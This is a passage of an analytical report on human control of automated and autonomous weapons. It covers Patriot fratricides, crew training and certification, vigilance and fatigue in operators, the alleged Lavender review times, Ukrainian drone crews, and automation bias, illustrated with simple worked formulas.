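Hawley draws a stark conclusion from Patriot: an automated system with an inadequately trained crew is "a de facto fully automated system". A simple formula makes the claim easier to test. Let *m* be the share of friendly aircraft that the software wrongly classes as targets, and *c* the share of those errors that the crew catch in time. The share of friendly aircraft that the weapon attacks is then

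*m* × (1 − *c*).

If the software misclassifies one friendly aircraft in 1,000 and the crew catch 80 per cent of these errors, the weapon attacks one friendly aircraft in 5,000. If they catch none, it attacks one in 1,000, as it would with no crew. Hawley in effect claims that *c* is close to zero for a poorly trained crew. The formula also shows that two crews with the same weapon can have very different accident rates.

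The Tornado case fits the claim fairly well. The Patriot crew checked for a transponder reply, but the software's criteria already included the lack of one, so the check added little independent evidence. It is less clear that training was the decisive gap, because the British board listed eight contributory factors, including the broad missile profile, the missing codes and the aircraft's route. A more expert crew might have held fire, but it might also have been misled by the same screen.

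The formula fits the F/A-18 case less well. The launchers were in standby, so the battery would not have fired without a person's order. People therefore helped cause the firing, in addition to failing to catch the software's error. In some circumstances, a crew that misunderstands its weapon can be worse than no crew, which the formula leaves out.

"Inadequately trained" also needs a definition that does not depend on the accident. The Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado held the qualifications the Army required, and Hawley admits he is no longer sure what adequate training means for this work. One solution is to measure *c* directly, by inserting false tracks into simulated battles and counting how many the crew stop. Hawley's evidence is mainly the 2003 incidents and years of watching tests, not such a count. He had also warned the Army about automatic mode in 1992, so he had some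 stake in the diagnosis, but the Army's board and the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, reached similar views on training.

The claim is too strong if applied to all weapons, but it is hard to dismiss as a warning against treating an operator's mere presence as human control.

### What the Army changed

The Army responded by adding a control called Weapon Safe, which prevents a battery from engaging a track until an operator explicitly agrees. This gives commanders the protection they wanted from putting launchers in standby, without the risk that a single order would lead to an automatic launch. The Army also added more oversight to the chain of command for firing, included incidents like those of 2003 in training and taught crews to question the software's classifications.

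Weapon Safe makes the battery hold fire when a crew freezes, but it does nothing about a crew that agrees to whatever the screen shows. The Army relied on training to address that problem, and the early results were poor. *Developing Effective Adaptive Missile Crews and Command and Control Teams* (Hawley and Mares, 2007) reports that before a major software test in 2006, the test unit completed its training events without reaching the performance goals. According to Hawley, simulated fratricides were still "all-too-frequent" during the test. Because the unit was poorly trained, the test could not show how well the new software and procedures would have worked with a well-trained crew.

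Hawley's team then demonstrated a different kind of training, with expert instructors and repeated practice on specific weaknesses. The demonstration went well, and units could later acquire the equipment, but there was little follow-up on the teaching method, which the team considered most important. In 2017 Hawley found that training times had still not grown substantially and that crews still made errors like those of 2003 when tests departed from the script.

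Units preparing to deploy overseas got harder practice. Graves and colleagues watched certification events with three or four simulated air battles a day, each lasting 20 to 45 minutes. Evaluators changed the scenarios while they were running, cut communications and reviewed each battle with the crew afterwards. This was much closer to the training with "unbriefed surprises" that the Defense Science Board had asked for.

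The same researchers built the Patriot Cognitive Skills Trainer, a desktop course for new control officers and assistants. It concentrates on decisions and leaves out the real system's switches and secret capabilities. Soldiers see a series of radar pictures from a fictional war, choose or rank their actions, and name the facts that influenced their choices. The program compares their answers with the consensus of a panel of Patriot experts. The course has five modules, which get gradually harder and offer less help.

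Twenty soldiers tried it at Fort Bragg, taking an average of two hours and 13 minutes. The average score was 76 per cent on the beginner module, 64 per cent on the intermediate one, and 53, 42 and 48 per cent on the three advanced ones. The spread between soldiers is at least as important as these averages. Scores ranged from 38 to 100 per cent on the beginner module and from 0 to 93 per cent on the last. A certification test of easy cases would have missed much of the difference between soldiers.

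The scores do not show that the course works. Each module was harder than the one before, so the scores reflect difficulty as well as learning, and some soldiers may have been tired by the end. The evidence of improvement is the soldiers' ratings of their own skills before and after the course, though they seem to have given both ratings afterward. Ratings rose in all 11 areas, by between half a point and one point on a scale of 0 to 7, and the rise was statistically significant in six. Countering wrongly classified tracks, the skill most relevant to 2003, was not among the six. The study had no comparison group and no commissioned officers, although lieutenants usually make the firing decision.

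Some soldiers also disputed the experts' answers, for instance because their own battery's procedures differed. The experts had sometimes disagreed with each other before reaching a consensus. A low score can therefore mean that a soldier missed something or followed a different but defensible rule.

### Skill decay

Operators also lose skills they do not use. Automation speeds this up, because an operator who mostly watches gets little hands-on practice. Hawley considers the complex skills needed to supervise automation harder to retain than simpler ones, but gives no figures for how quickly Patriot crews lose them. This evidence is therefore not enough to decide whether an armed force should retest operators every three months or every year.

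Simulators help only if they present the right problems. Graves and colleagues note that an operator on normal duty might wait many years to meet the situations in their simulator, so practice on the real system is no substitute. But Hawley and colleagues estimate that after about three uses with the same group, trainees recognise a scenario and start playing to win the exercise. Once an unusual event becomes part of the standard course, crews may also learn the correct response to it without being better prepared for the next surprise.

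Israel's Patriot force dealt with skill decay by giving certified operators periodic hands-on exams. Anyone who failed automatically lost the right to serve on alert. Such exams catch decline whatever its cause, even if nobody knows how fast skills decay on average. They need to be frequent enough, though, and an armed force could find a sensible interval by testing the same crews one, three and six months after certification.

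### Are Aegis crews better trained?

In 1988 the US Navy cruiser USS Vincennes, which used the Aegis air-defence system, shot down an Iranian airliner. According to Hawley and colleagues, the Navy concluded after more than ten years of research that Aegis crews needed practice in adapting to ambiguous situations and in working as a team. The Army's researchers presented this as a lesson for Patriot. In its 2006 software test, the Army also tried out a new coordination centre in the Patriot battalion's command post. Hawley compares this centre to the combat information centre on an Aegis cruiser, and interprets the Army's trial of it as a tacit admission that two people in a van could no longer run engagements.

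A more recent accident casts doubt on Aegis as the solution. On 22 December 2024, the Aegis cruiser USS Gettysburg shot down a US Navy F/A-18F over the Red Sea. *U.S. Navy Releases Findings of Investigation on USS Truman's Eventful Deployment* (The Aviationist, 2025) reports that both crew members ejected and survived, and that a second missile missed another jet by about 100 feet. Task & Purpose reports that investigators found the captain's decision to fire "neither reasonable nor prudent".

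The War Zone's *F/A-18 Super Hornet Shot Down By Navy Cruiser Investigation Findings Released* reports that investigators also cited a lack of integrated training between the cruiser and the rest of its carrier group. Marine Corps Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025) describes how confusion built up on the evening of the shootdown. Not every unit had received the air-defence plan, a data link failed for about three hours, and some radio messages went unanswered. Commanders also reassigned returning strike jets to defend against drones and missiles.

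A fair comparison of Aegis and Patriot training would need error rates for similar situations, which the accident reports do not provide. One accident and the Navy's research programme are not enough to show which training is better. But the crew of the Gettysburg and the Patriot crew that fired on the Tornado both lacked part of the shared air picture, and both fired at aircraft from their own side. A crew can practise for months in its own van or ship without learning how confusing it is to lose a link to other units.

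### What to require of training

A requirement for operators of an autonomous weapon could set a minimum number of practice hours, but it should count only supervised practice at fighting simulated battles, with feedback. The maintenance half of the US assistants' course would then not count. Completing the minimum should not be enough to qualify, since some trainees will need twice as long as others to reach the standard.

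The final test needs hard cases that the crew have not seen. Based on Patriot's history, these could include a friendly aircraft with a dead transponder, a false missile track, a lost data link and an order whose effect depends on the current mode. Testers have to mix these with simulated enemy attacks, or a crew could pass by never firing. Some tests should include the headquarters and aircraft that the crew will work with in war. Crews should repeat the test at set intervals and after major software changes, and they should lose their certificate if they fail. The Pentagon's test director found that a later Patriot upgrade required more expertise than the Army's training standard called for.

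Armed forces need a separate rule for how long operators stay in post. Of the 20 soldiers who tried the cognitive trainer, 11 had been in their current assignment for six months or less. An armed force could require operators to stay for, say, two years after they qualify, and avoid splitting up certified crews without good reason. This would limit promotions and flexibility, so personnel departments will probably resist it more than they would resist a new simulator.

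A crew's certificate can limit which modes the crew may use. Patriot units already have graded certificates that keep soldiers from attempting tasks beyond their level, and Weapon Safe can enforce a limit on firing. A newly qualified crew could work only with Weapon Safe on, which would also give it more practice at making decisions. It could then earn access to automatic mode by catching enough false tracks in tests.

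In a mass missile attack, a new crew may be unable to approve each shot in time, and Hawley accepts that automatic mode is necessary then. After the F/A-18 was lost, the Air Force required its own approval for every Patriot shot. Hawley judges that this practically took Patriot out of the war, because ballistic missiles leave too little time to ask. A rule that limits which modes a crew may use must therefore also require at least one crew with the higher certificate on every shift at a battery facing such attacks.

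## Attention, fatigue and reaction time

The operator of an automated weapon mostly waits, and people are bad at staying alert for rare events. When one occurs, operators have to work out what is happening before they can act, which takes even longer if they are tired. A crew that stops every false track in a test at 10 a.m. may therefore miss one at 4 a.m. the next day, despite having the same training and certificate. Some people cope with long waits and fatigue much better than others.

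### How attention fades during a watch

Vigilance is the ability to keep watching for a rare event over a long period. Klein and Feltmate (2025), in *The vigilance decrement*, trace research on it to 1948, when the psychologist Norman Mackworth showed that people watching for brief signals miss more of them as time passes. The drop was clear after the first half-hour. A half-hour break, feedback on their performance or even a telephone call could reduce or remove it. Urging them to be especially attentive had no effect, so ordering operators to stay alert is a poor safeguard.

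According to *Generalized Deep Learning EEG Models for Cross-Participant and Cross-Task Detection*, the decline in performance typically appears within the first 20 to 35 minutes of a task, with half of it in the first 15, and it comes sooner when the task is harder. An operator on a six-hour watch may therefore spend most of the watch performing worse than in the first few minutes.

Attention suffers most when the thing to look for is rare. In *Neural signatures of vigilance decrements predict behavioural errors before they occur* (Karimi-Rouzbahani, Woolgar and Rich, 2021), volunteers watched dots move along marked paths towards an object in the middle of a screen. Most dots turned away before they reached the object, but if one kept going, the volunteer had to press a button before it hit. This task is fairly close to stopping a mistaken engagement.

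When half of the relevant dots failed to turn, volunteers missed 29 per cent of these failures in the first two minutes and about 17 per cent later. When 6 per cent failed to turn, the share missed rose from 40 per cent to as much as 76 per cent within about half an hour, and volunteers reacted more slowly to the failures they caught. Each two-minute block contained only two of the rare failures, so the exact percentages are uncertain, but performance clearly improved when failures were common and worsened when they were rare.

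This creates a problem for designers, because better software makes errors rarer. To take invented figures, suppose an upgrade halves the share of friendly aircraft that Patriot's software misclassifies, but the crew now see so few errors that they catch 60 per cent of them instead of 80. By the formula given earlier, the battery then attacks as many friendly aircraft as before. A test of the new software without a crew, or with a crew who see a false track every five minutes, would not show this effect.

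Researchers still disagree about what declines. It may be sensitivity, which is how well a person can tell one kind of object from another. Or people may raise their decision threshold and want more evidence before they act. Klein and Feltmate describe two studies from 1963, among the first to separate these explanations, that reached opposite conclusions. Some later researchers thought the threshold mattered more when events are slow and sensitivity more when they are fast, but others have recently challenged the evidence for a loss of sensitivity. People may also stop looking at the screen, or look at it while thinking about something else. In the data, this is hard to distinguish from a mixture of lower sensitivity and a higher threshold.

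The remedy for a missed stop depends on its cause. If operators have become reluctant to press stop, an armed force can make clear that nobody will punish them for stopping a valid engagement, or mix in practice alarms so that real ones seem more likely. In one experiment that Klein and Feltmate review, people reported more targets when targets were common, though they also raised more false alarms. A louder alarm may be enough for an operator who has looked away, but it does little for one who is looking at the track and can't identify it.

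### Who gets worse, and on what

Some people's performance can improve during a task even when the average falls. In the experiment in *An investigation of cardiac vagal tone over time*, average performance fell during the task, as expected, but between one third and two thirds of the participants did better in the third block than in the first. A break then helped only about half to two thirds of them. Some of this is surely chance, since anyone's score varies a little between blocks. The researchers also made the comparison only informally. An armed force would have to test the same operators on several days to find out who consistently performs well throughout a long task.

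How well an operator sustains attention depends on the task as well as the person. *The WACDT, a modern vigilance task for network defense* compares two versions of a task modelled on computer network defense. Over time, 24 of 25 participants got worse on the version with a changing display, while 24 of 25 got better on the static version. A general attention test is therefore a risky way to choose operators, because someone who does well on it could still lose focus when using the weapon's own display.

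People also become less consistent. *A vigilance decrement comes along with an executive control decrement* reports that as nearly 600 people worked, their average reaction time rose, their reaction times varied more from one moment to the next, and they had more lapses, in which they responded very late or not at all. For a weapon with a short decision window, the lapses may well matter more than the slower average.

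Performance feedback is one of the more promising remedies for declining attention. In *Periodic performance feedback and cognitive ability interactively mitigate the vigilance decrement*, Robison, Flores and Rudd (2026) gave 595 students a nine-minute task that involved picking out a zero among similar letters. All the students had a ten-second pause after each of the five blocks, and about half were also shown their accuracy score during the pause. Sensitivity fell by 0.17 points per block in the group without scores and by only 0.03 in the group with them. The task was far shorter than a military watch. The students also had no reason to care about the task, so feedback may have given them a motive that a missile crew already has.

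Feedback is also harder to give on a real weapon, because someone has to know the right answer, and a crew can't be scored on a night when nothing happened. The system would have to insert simulated tracks into the live picture and reliably keep the weapon from firing at them. Giving feedback only in training is safer, but it may improve detection without preventing performance from declining during a task. Robison and colleagues cite a study in which soldiers who had trained with feedback were better at spotting roadside bombs in a later test without it, but their performance still declined during the test.

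### Getting back into control

An operator needs time between noticing a warning and being ready to act on it. After an hour of watching, the operator may need to find the track, recall which mode the weapon is in, check what has changed and decide whether the warning is right. A gunner who has been aiming the weapon by hand already knows most of this.

In *Human–Machine Interfaces in Autonomous Weapon Systems*, a study for the United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research, Puscas (2022) points out that a remote operator knows the weapon and its surroundings only through an interface. It must help the operator keep up with the situation as well as override the weapon, and a prominent stop button does only the second. If the display shows a track's current position but not its path over the last two minutes, an operator who looked away has to guess what they missed.

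Puscas draws on research on cars, where the same problem arises when a driver has to take over from automation. In a driving-simulator study published in 2017, Alexander Eriksson and Neville Stanton asked 26 drivers to take back control in situations that were not emergencies. The fastest response took about 2 seconds and the slowest about 26. People would hurry more if a missile were about to launch, so these times don't carry over to weapons. But when response times vary this widely, designing for the typical person is risky, because a system that allows ten seconds would give most of those drivers enough time but not the slowest.

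### A worked example

Designers can calculate the disadvantage of designing for a typical operator. In an example with illustrative numbers, a weapon has a 20-second decision window, and two certified operators take turns supervising it. Operator A takes a median of 8 seconds to stop a mistaken engagement, and Operator B takes a median of 12 seconds.

Response times usually have a long tail of slow cases, and a lognormal distribution is a common way to describe this. It means that the logarithms of the times follow a bell curve. If *w* is the window, *m* the operator's median and *s* the spread (the standard deviation of the logarithms), the share of responses that come too late is

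1 − Φ(ln(*w*/*m*) / *s*),

where Φ is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below a given value. With a spread of 0.5 for both operators, about two thirds of A's responses take between 5 and 13 seconds.

| | Operator A | Operator B |
|---|---|---|
| Median response time | 8 seconds | 12 seconds |
| Late with a 20-second window | 3% | 15% |
| Late if 30 per cent slower from fatigue | 10% | 31% |
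| Late if the median stays the same but the spread rises to 0.7 | 10% | 23% |
| Window needed to be late only 1% of the time | 26 seconds | 38 seconds |

Operator B takes 50 per cent longer to respond than operator A but is late more than four times as often. Fatigue that slows both by the same percentage adds 7 percentage points to A's failure rate and 16 to B's. Less consistent responses cause similar harm even when the median reaction time doesn't change, so a unit that tracks only typical reaction times could miss the problem.

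Suppose the designer models A and B as a single operator whose median response time is the geometric mean of theirs, about 9.8 seconds. The designer would predict that 7.7 per cent of responses will be late, but if the two operators share the work equally, 9.3 per cent are late. The prediction is too low because the slower operator adds more late responses than the faster one saves. Neither figure matches the rate on a given shift, which is either 3 per cent or 15 per cent, depending on the operator.

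The designer multiplies the median by about 3.2 to find the window that keeps late responses down to 1 per cent, shown in the last row of the table. A window of 26 seconds would be enough for A but not for B. If the window must stay at 20 seconds, only operators with a median of about 6 seconds or less would meet the standard, so even A would fail. The armed force could then look for faster operators, improve the display or accept more mistakes.

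The calculation assumes that the operator eventually notices every warning. If B misses 10 per cent of warnings altogether, B would fail to stop about 11 per cent of mistaken engagements even with 38 seconds, and a longer window would barely help. Testers therefore need to count missed warnings separately from late responses, because more time reduces only late responses.

### Several weapons for one person

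Armed forces hope that one operator will be able to supervise many drones. Researchers who work on teams of robots have a simple formula for the maximum:

number of vehicles = neglect time / interaction time + 1.

Neglect time is how long a vehicle can go without attention before its performance drops too far. Interaction time is how long the operator needs to restore that performance. If each drone can operate unattended for 60 seconds and then needs 10 seconds of attention, the operator can attend to six others before the first needs attention again, and so can handle seven in all.

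Mary Cummings, an engineer who studies how people supervise drones, objected that this leaves out the time a vehicle spends waiting. A drone may wait because the operator is busy with another one, or because the operator hasn't noticed that it needs help. Cummings's correction adds this waiting time to the interaction time:

number of vehicles = neglect time / (interaction time + waiting time) + 1.

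A 5-second wait lowers the limit in the example from seven drones to five. In a simulation Cummings and Paul Mitchell published in 2008, waiting times cut the predicted number of vehicles an operator could control by up to 67 per cent, mostly because operators lost track of the situation. Even with a highly automated system, where the operator stepped in only for exceptions, the number fell by 36 per cent.

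The results of both formulas vary between operators. An operator who needs 20 seconds per drone instead of 10 can handle four drones by the first formula. If this operator also keeps drones waiting for 10 seconds, the second formula gives three. Neglect time also depends partly on the operator, because someone who plans poor routes or sets the search area badly will have to correct the drone sooner. If that reduces the neglect time to 40 seconds, the limit falls to two. A manufacturer could truthfully advertise five drones per operator based on its own test pilots, even if many of the buyer's operators can manage only two or three.

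Even the corrected formula gives optimistic results for weapons, because it uses average times and several drones can need attention at once. Suppose operators A and B from the previous example each supervise two weapons with 20-second windows, and the second weapon gives a warning 6 seconds after the first. A deals with the first in 8 seconds, which leaves 18 for the second and raises the chance of being late from 3 to about 5 per cent. B takes 12 seconds, which leaves only 14 and raises the chance from 15 to 38 per cent. An extra weapon can add much more risk with a slow operator than with a fast one. Limits on weapons per person should therefore come from tests in which several go wrong at once. Simultaneous failures are also more likely in war, since an enemy who jams one drone will probably jam those near it.

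### The review times alleged in Gaza

An incoming missile limits how long an operator has to decide, but in other cases the people in charge set the time for review. In April 2024, +972 Magazine and the Hebrew-language site Local Call published interviews with six Israeli intelligence officers about Lavender, software that, according to them, had marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants. One officer described spending about 20 seconds on each target, mainly to confirm that the person was a man, and reviewing dozens a day. The officers said the army knew from a sample that the software was wrong in roughly one case in ten.

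The Israeli military denied using artificial intelligence to identify terrorists or predict whether someone is one. It described Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence sources, and said analysts must independently check whether each target meets the definitions in international law and the military's own rules.

The 20-second figure comes from anonymous witnesses and may not be typical of all reviewers. Israel's account describes what analysts are required to do, and some of them may do much less. Records of how long each file stayed open would largely settle how long reviews took, but only the military could publish them.

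Lavender is a decision-support system, and its design does not require a decision within 20 seconds. If the allegation is correct, the limit came from the number of targets and the pressure to approve them, and a commander could have allowed ten minutes. Short reviews also magnify differences between reviewers. In 20 seconds, a fast reader who knows the area might find a contradiction in a file, while a slower colleague might read only the name and sex.

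### Drone crews on shift work

The best data on fatigue among people who operate armed drones come from a US Air Force squadron that flew the MQ-1 Predator over Iraq and Afghanistan from Nellis Air Force Base in Nevada. The Predator is remotely piloted, not autonomous, but its crews watch screens for long hours. An earlier survey had found much more fatigue and burnout in the squadron than among the crews of a radar aircraft. The squadron then replaced its pilots' weekly shift changes with a roster in which crews worked six days, had three days off and changed shift once a month.

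A year later, in December 2006, Tvaryanas, Platte and colleagues (2008), in *A Resurvey of Shift Work-Related Fatigue in MQ-1 Predator Unmanned Aircraft System*, surveyed 37 pilots and 29 sensor operators, who control the aircraft's cameras. Tvaryanas and MacPherson (2009), in *Fatigue in pilots of remotely piloted aircraft before and after shift work*, report what appears to be the same survey. The new roster had not significantly reduced fatigue. About half of the crew members had a level of daytime sleepiness likely to affect work and safety.

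Among respondents from one squadron who worked the same kind of roster, 41 per cent said they had a moderate or high chance of falling asleep at the controls during a boring stretch, while 26 per cent said it never happened. A rule about rosters alone would therefore not have made them equally alert.

Crew members who slept badly or had too little time for family and friends tended to be more tired. Those who had done shift work for longer also tended to be more tired, which suggests that people don't simply get used to it. The average crew member slept 6.4 hours a day.

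Tvaryanas and colleagues also simulated four rosters over 180 days. Predicted performance on permanent night shifts was about as good as on the squadron's monthly rotation, but only if crews kept sleeping during the day on their days off. In the survey, about a quarter of the crew said they often kept their working hours on days off, and another quarter said they never did. The survey found no clear link between this habit and fatigue, so the simulation may overstate the habit's effect.

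None of the simulated rosters beat the current one, because the squadron had too few people to provide enough days off, however the shifts were arranged. It had 6.8 crews for each control station, while the Air Force required 12.

The survey relied on volunteers' own reports and did not measure mistakes. Very tired people may have been especially keen to answer, or too tired to do so. Tvaryanas and colleagues cite a small study of US Army drone crews, who detected and recognised fewer targets at night and reacted more slowly. Another study predicted almost three times as many accidents with tired crews, but it was a computer simulation that nobody had checked against real accidents. It is therefore fairly clear that many Predator crews were too tired, but it is unclear how many errors their fatigue caused.

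### Sleep loss and judgement

Tiredness also affects what people notice and how they reason. Much of the military evidence comes from Norway, whose officer schools run long exercises with very little sleep.

In an experiment published in 2001, young lieutenants who were under severe stress and short of sleep were ordered to fire at a target area. They thought they had live ammunition and that the targets were dummies, but the targets were people. Fifty-nine per cent of the lieutenants fired. The rest all said they had noticed the people, but only one tried to warn the others.

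These figures are all for exhausted students, so they don't show how many rested students would have fired. Even so, people in the same state and under the same order behaved very differently. For weapon crews, the more useful finding may be that those who held fire said nothing. A force that adds a second operator as a safeguard relies on that person to speak up, but an operator can be alert enough to notice a mistake and still do nothing to stop it. Giving the second operator a separate stop control would help, since they could then act without having to persuade anyone.

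*The Impact of Partial Sleep Deprivation on Moral Reasoning in Military Officers* (Olsen, Pallesen and Eid, 2010) tested 71 Norwegian army and navy cadets. Each judged five moral dilemmas twice, once rested and once after five days with about two and a half hours of sleep a night. The order varied between cadets, so practice should not explain the results. When short of sleep, the cadets reasoned much less from general principles such as fairness and much more from rules.

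Fatigue affected some cadets more than others. The 24 who reasoned most from principles when rested lost much of this ability when tired, and turned to rules and their own interests instead. The 23 who reasoned least from principles were unaffected. If this is right, an armed force that selects operators for their moral reasoning when rested may lose much of the advantage once they are tired.

Part of this contrast is probably regression to the mean. The highest scorers on one test usually score lower on the next, because some of them were lucky the first time. This would exaggerate the fall among the best reasoners. It would also tend to raise the scores of the weakest, which could hide a real decline in that group. A third test, used only to sort the cadets into groups, would have avoided the problem.

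If the rules of engagement are sound and cover the situation, a tired operator supervising a weapon may do better by following them than by improvising. Relying on the rules is dangerous in situations they do not cover.

Ordinary night work has a milder effect. Sunde, Harris and colleagues (2024), in *Moral decision-making at night and the impact of night work*, had 30 young adults work simulated night shifts and judge dilemmas at 3:30 a.m. Their average score for principled reasoning was about 46, compared with 51 in the daytime. Lasting differences between participants were larger, with a standard deviation of about 12 points. On this measure, who is on duty matters more than whether it is night, at least for healthy young people on their second night shift.

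Other studies also found that people differ in how well they withstand sleep loss. *The effects of 53 hours of sleep deprivation on moral judgment* (Killgore et al., 2007) found that people with high emotional intelligence changed their moral judgements less after more than two days awake. In *Military tactical adaptive decision making during simulated military operational stress*, 48 US servicemen went through two days of stress with half their usual time to sleep and half the food they needed. Their tactical decision scores fell by only 1.7 per cent on average, but some men improved while others got worse. Those who improved were on average fitter and more conscientious, and rated themselves as more resilient.

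The studies show average differences between groups, which is not enough to reliably predict how one person will perform. An armed force would learn more by testing each candidate on the actual task after a night without sleep than by selecting operators by these traits. Such tests are unpleasant and take days to recover from, so they are probably practical only for the most dangerous posts.

Sleep loss also affects planning, which matters for weapons that people control mainly by setting limits beforehand. Olsen, Pallesen and Espevik (2013), in *The impact of partial sleep deprivation on military naval officers’ ability*, gave naval cadets a mission in a ship simulator and ten minutes to list every moral and tactical problem that might come up. The rested cadets listed an average of 2.96 moral problems, such as the risk of hitting civilians with artillery. After five days with two and a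 half hours of sleep a day, they listed 2.02. The number of tactical problems fell from 4.70 to 3.51.

The problems the tired cadets listed were not significantly less important on average, so the cadets mostly thought of fewer problems. They may still have listed the obvious ones because training had drilled them in. Planners could therefore write a list of likely problems while they are rested and give it to whoever sets the weapon's limits at night. The list would not help with problems specific to that night's mission.

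### Ukrainian drone crews

The war in Ukraine shows how a shortage of operators and attacks on them affect these safeguards. According to an opinion article in The Cipher Brief, one Ukrainian brigade lost up to 70 per cent of its drone operators in a single week as Russia's elite drone unit, Rubicon, hunted them behind the front. Many front-line units have only 50 to 60 per cent of the soldiers they should have, and some have 30 per cent. Getting a wounded soldier to hospital can take one to three days.

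The article covers losses and shortages but not hours of sleep or length of watches, so the effect on operators' attention is an inference, though a fairly safe one. The Predator squadron had a little over half the crews it needed, and its members were chronically tired even though they worked from a base in Nevada and went home after each shift. A Ukrainian unit at half strength has the same kind of shortage with much less chance to rest. When a brigade loses most of its operators in a week, their replacements are also likely to be less experienced, so the users a designer had in mind can change within days.

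In Ukraine, the volume of targets also limits the time available to check each one. The country's Avengers software analyses video from drones and cameras and can identify up to 12,000 pieces of Russian equipment and other military targets a week. People still confirm the targets and decide which to attack. At two minutes each, checking 12,000 targets would take 400 hours a week, which is full-time work for ten analysts at 40 hours each. At 20 seconds each, two analysts could do it. A unit that has lost half its staff will be under strong pressure to take the shorter time, whatever its rules require. The Cipher Brief article warns that exhausted analysts in Ukraine may end up "rubber-stamping" the software's suggestions, though it presents this as a risk rather than something that has been measured there.

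For some tasks, Ukraine no longer requires a human decision each time. Its Octopus interceptor is designed to find and destroy incoming drones without a person approving each interception. Waiting for approvals during a mass attack could let more drones through to hit soldiers and civilians. The targets also have no crew. Ukraine's defence minister, Mykhailo Fedorov, also wants to take drone operators off the battlefield, first by letting them work from anywhere in the country and eventually by making the drones fully autonomous.

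Remote work would make operators safer and should help them sleep, but it won't prevent fatigue if there are too few people to share the shifts. The Predator crews were thousands of kilometres from the fighting and still had trouble staying awake. Working remotely could also be more monotonous, and a commander who sees operators in a warm, safe room may be tempted to give them longer hours and more drones.

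### What the remedies cost

A requirement on duty hours should limit time at the screen as well as the length of the shift. Research on vigilance suggests swapping operators every 20 to 30 minutes when they have little to do but watch. Staffing one seat for all 168 hours of the week takes about four people working 40 hours each. If they spend only half of each shift at the screen, it takes eight, though those away from the screen can do other work. Each swap also brings in someone who doesn't yet know the situation, so the two operators should overlap for a few minutes, and crews shouldn't swap during an attack.

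The Predator survey shows that limits on working hours do not guarantee sleep. An armed force can set aside eight hours for sleep, provide dark and quiet rooms, and let operators report that they are unfit without being punished, but some will still sleep badly. Software that monitors an operator's condition or a short reaction test before each watch might identify some of them.

Longer response windows help slow and tired operators most, but some weapons can provide the extra time more easily than others. In the worked example, operator B needed 38 seconds instead of 20. To gain those 18 seconds against a missile flying at one kilometre per second, a defence system must detect it 18 kilometres further away, which may require another radar or may be impossible because of the horizon. A drone that circles over its target can often wait 18 seconds with almost no disadvantage, unless the target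 is about to drive into a tunnel. It can also hold fire whenever the operator doesn't answer, whereas a missile-defence battery that did this would let a missile through each time its operator fell asleep.

Giving each operator fewer weapons also means that a unit needs more operators. To keep 60 drones in the air, it needs 12 operators if each supervises five, and 20 if each supervises three. Near the front, the lower limit puts eight more people in danger. A unit could instead give five drones to operators who have managed that many in tests and two or three to the rest, with lower limits for everyone late in a watch. This would use its people better than a single limit but would make planning harder, because the number of drones the unit could launch would depend on who was on duty and how long they had been working.

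Commanders will be tempted to waive all these rules when the fighting is worst and operators are most tired. Leaders of US special operations units have already waived rest rules to keep drone crews working round the clock. A stricter requirement would limit the number of active weapons based on the number of rested operators. A unit that lost half its crews would then have to keep some of its drones on the ground, or use them only in modes where they hold fire if the operator doesn't respond. In a mass attack, that could lead to more deaths than a tired operator's mistakes, so the rule would need an exception for weapons that fire only at missiles and drones.

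## Trust in the machine's recommendations

A rested operator with plenty of time can still fail by trusting the machine too much or too little. Too much trust leads to automation bias, and *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) distinguishes two forms of it. In an error of commission, a person follows wrong advice, as the Patriot crew did when they fired on the Tornado. In an error of omission, a person fails to act because the machine raised no alarm, for instance when an operator overlooks a bus full of civilians because the software hasn't marked it.

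The opposite mistake is algorithm aversion, rejecting a machine's advice even when it is sound. Kahn and colleagues give the USS Vincennes as an example. By their account, the ship's Aegis system correctly identified an Iranian aircraft as a civilian airliner, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected the identification. Telling all operators to be more sceptical would therefore prevent some accidents and cause others.

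### Sensitivity and decision threshold

Two operators with the same sensitivity can approve very different numbers of attacks if one has a higher decision threshold and so requires more evidence. Psychologists measure sensitivity, *d′*, as the number of standard deviations between how valid and invalid targets look to a person on average. An operator whose threshold is *c* standard deviations above the average invalid target approves a share 1 − Φ(*c*) of invalid targets and Φ(*d′* − *c*) of valid ones.

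Suppose three operators all have a sensitivity of 1.5, and valid and invalid targets are equally common. A neutral threshold lies halfway between the averages for the two kinds of target, at 0.75.

| Threshold | Invalid targets approved | Valid targets approved | Correct decisions overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half a unit below neutral | 40% | 89% | 75% |
| Neutral | 23% | 77% | 77% |
| Half a unit above neutral | 11% | 60% | 75% |

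These operators would all pass or all fail a requirement that specifies only sensitivity. They would also score almost the same on a test of overall accuracy, although the most permissive operator approves almost four times as many invalid targets as the strictest. The requirement therefore has to limit wrongful approvals and missed targets separately.

A recommendation from software is extra evidence, so it should lower the operator's threshold somewhat. If the software is right a share *r* of the time, the ideal reduction is

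ln(*r* / (1 − *r*)) / *d′*,

assuming that both kinds of mistake are equally bad and that the software's errors are unrelated to the operator's. For an operator with a sensitivity of 1.5, lowering the threshold by half a unit is correct if the software is right about 68 per cent of the time. The same reduction is automation bias if the software is right only 60 per cent of the time. It is aversion if the software is right 90 per cent of the time, because the threshold should then fall by almost 1.5 units. An operator's approval rate alone therefore can't show whether the operator trusts the machine too much.

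Killing civilians is usually worse than letting a truck escape, so approving a strike calls for a higher threshold of confidence. If the operator checks the software's answer against the same radar track or database the software used, their errors are closely related, and their agreement is only weak evidence that the answer is correct.

### An experiment in nine countries

*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) tested how people's knowledge of AI affects their reliance on it. It surveyed about 9,000 adults, roughly 1,000 in each of nine countries: Australia, Britain, China, France, Japan, Russia, South Korea, Sweden and the United States. The Russian and Chinese samples covered only people in cities.

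Participants looked at pictures of aircraft and decided whether each belonged to their own country's military or to an enemy, based on features such as the shape of the wings and tail. They had five practice rounds with feedback and no time limit. In the next ten rounds, they had 10 or 7 seconds to answer, and part of the aircraft was hidden. After answering, they usually received a recommendation from a supposed team member and could keep or change their answer.

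The researchers randomly varied whether the adviser was an AI algorithm or a human analyst, whether it had "undergone extensive testing and training" or was still being tested, and whether its advice was right or wrong. That makes eight conditions, and in a ninth, participants got no advice and could not change their answer.

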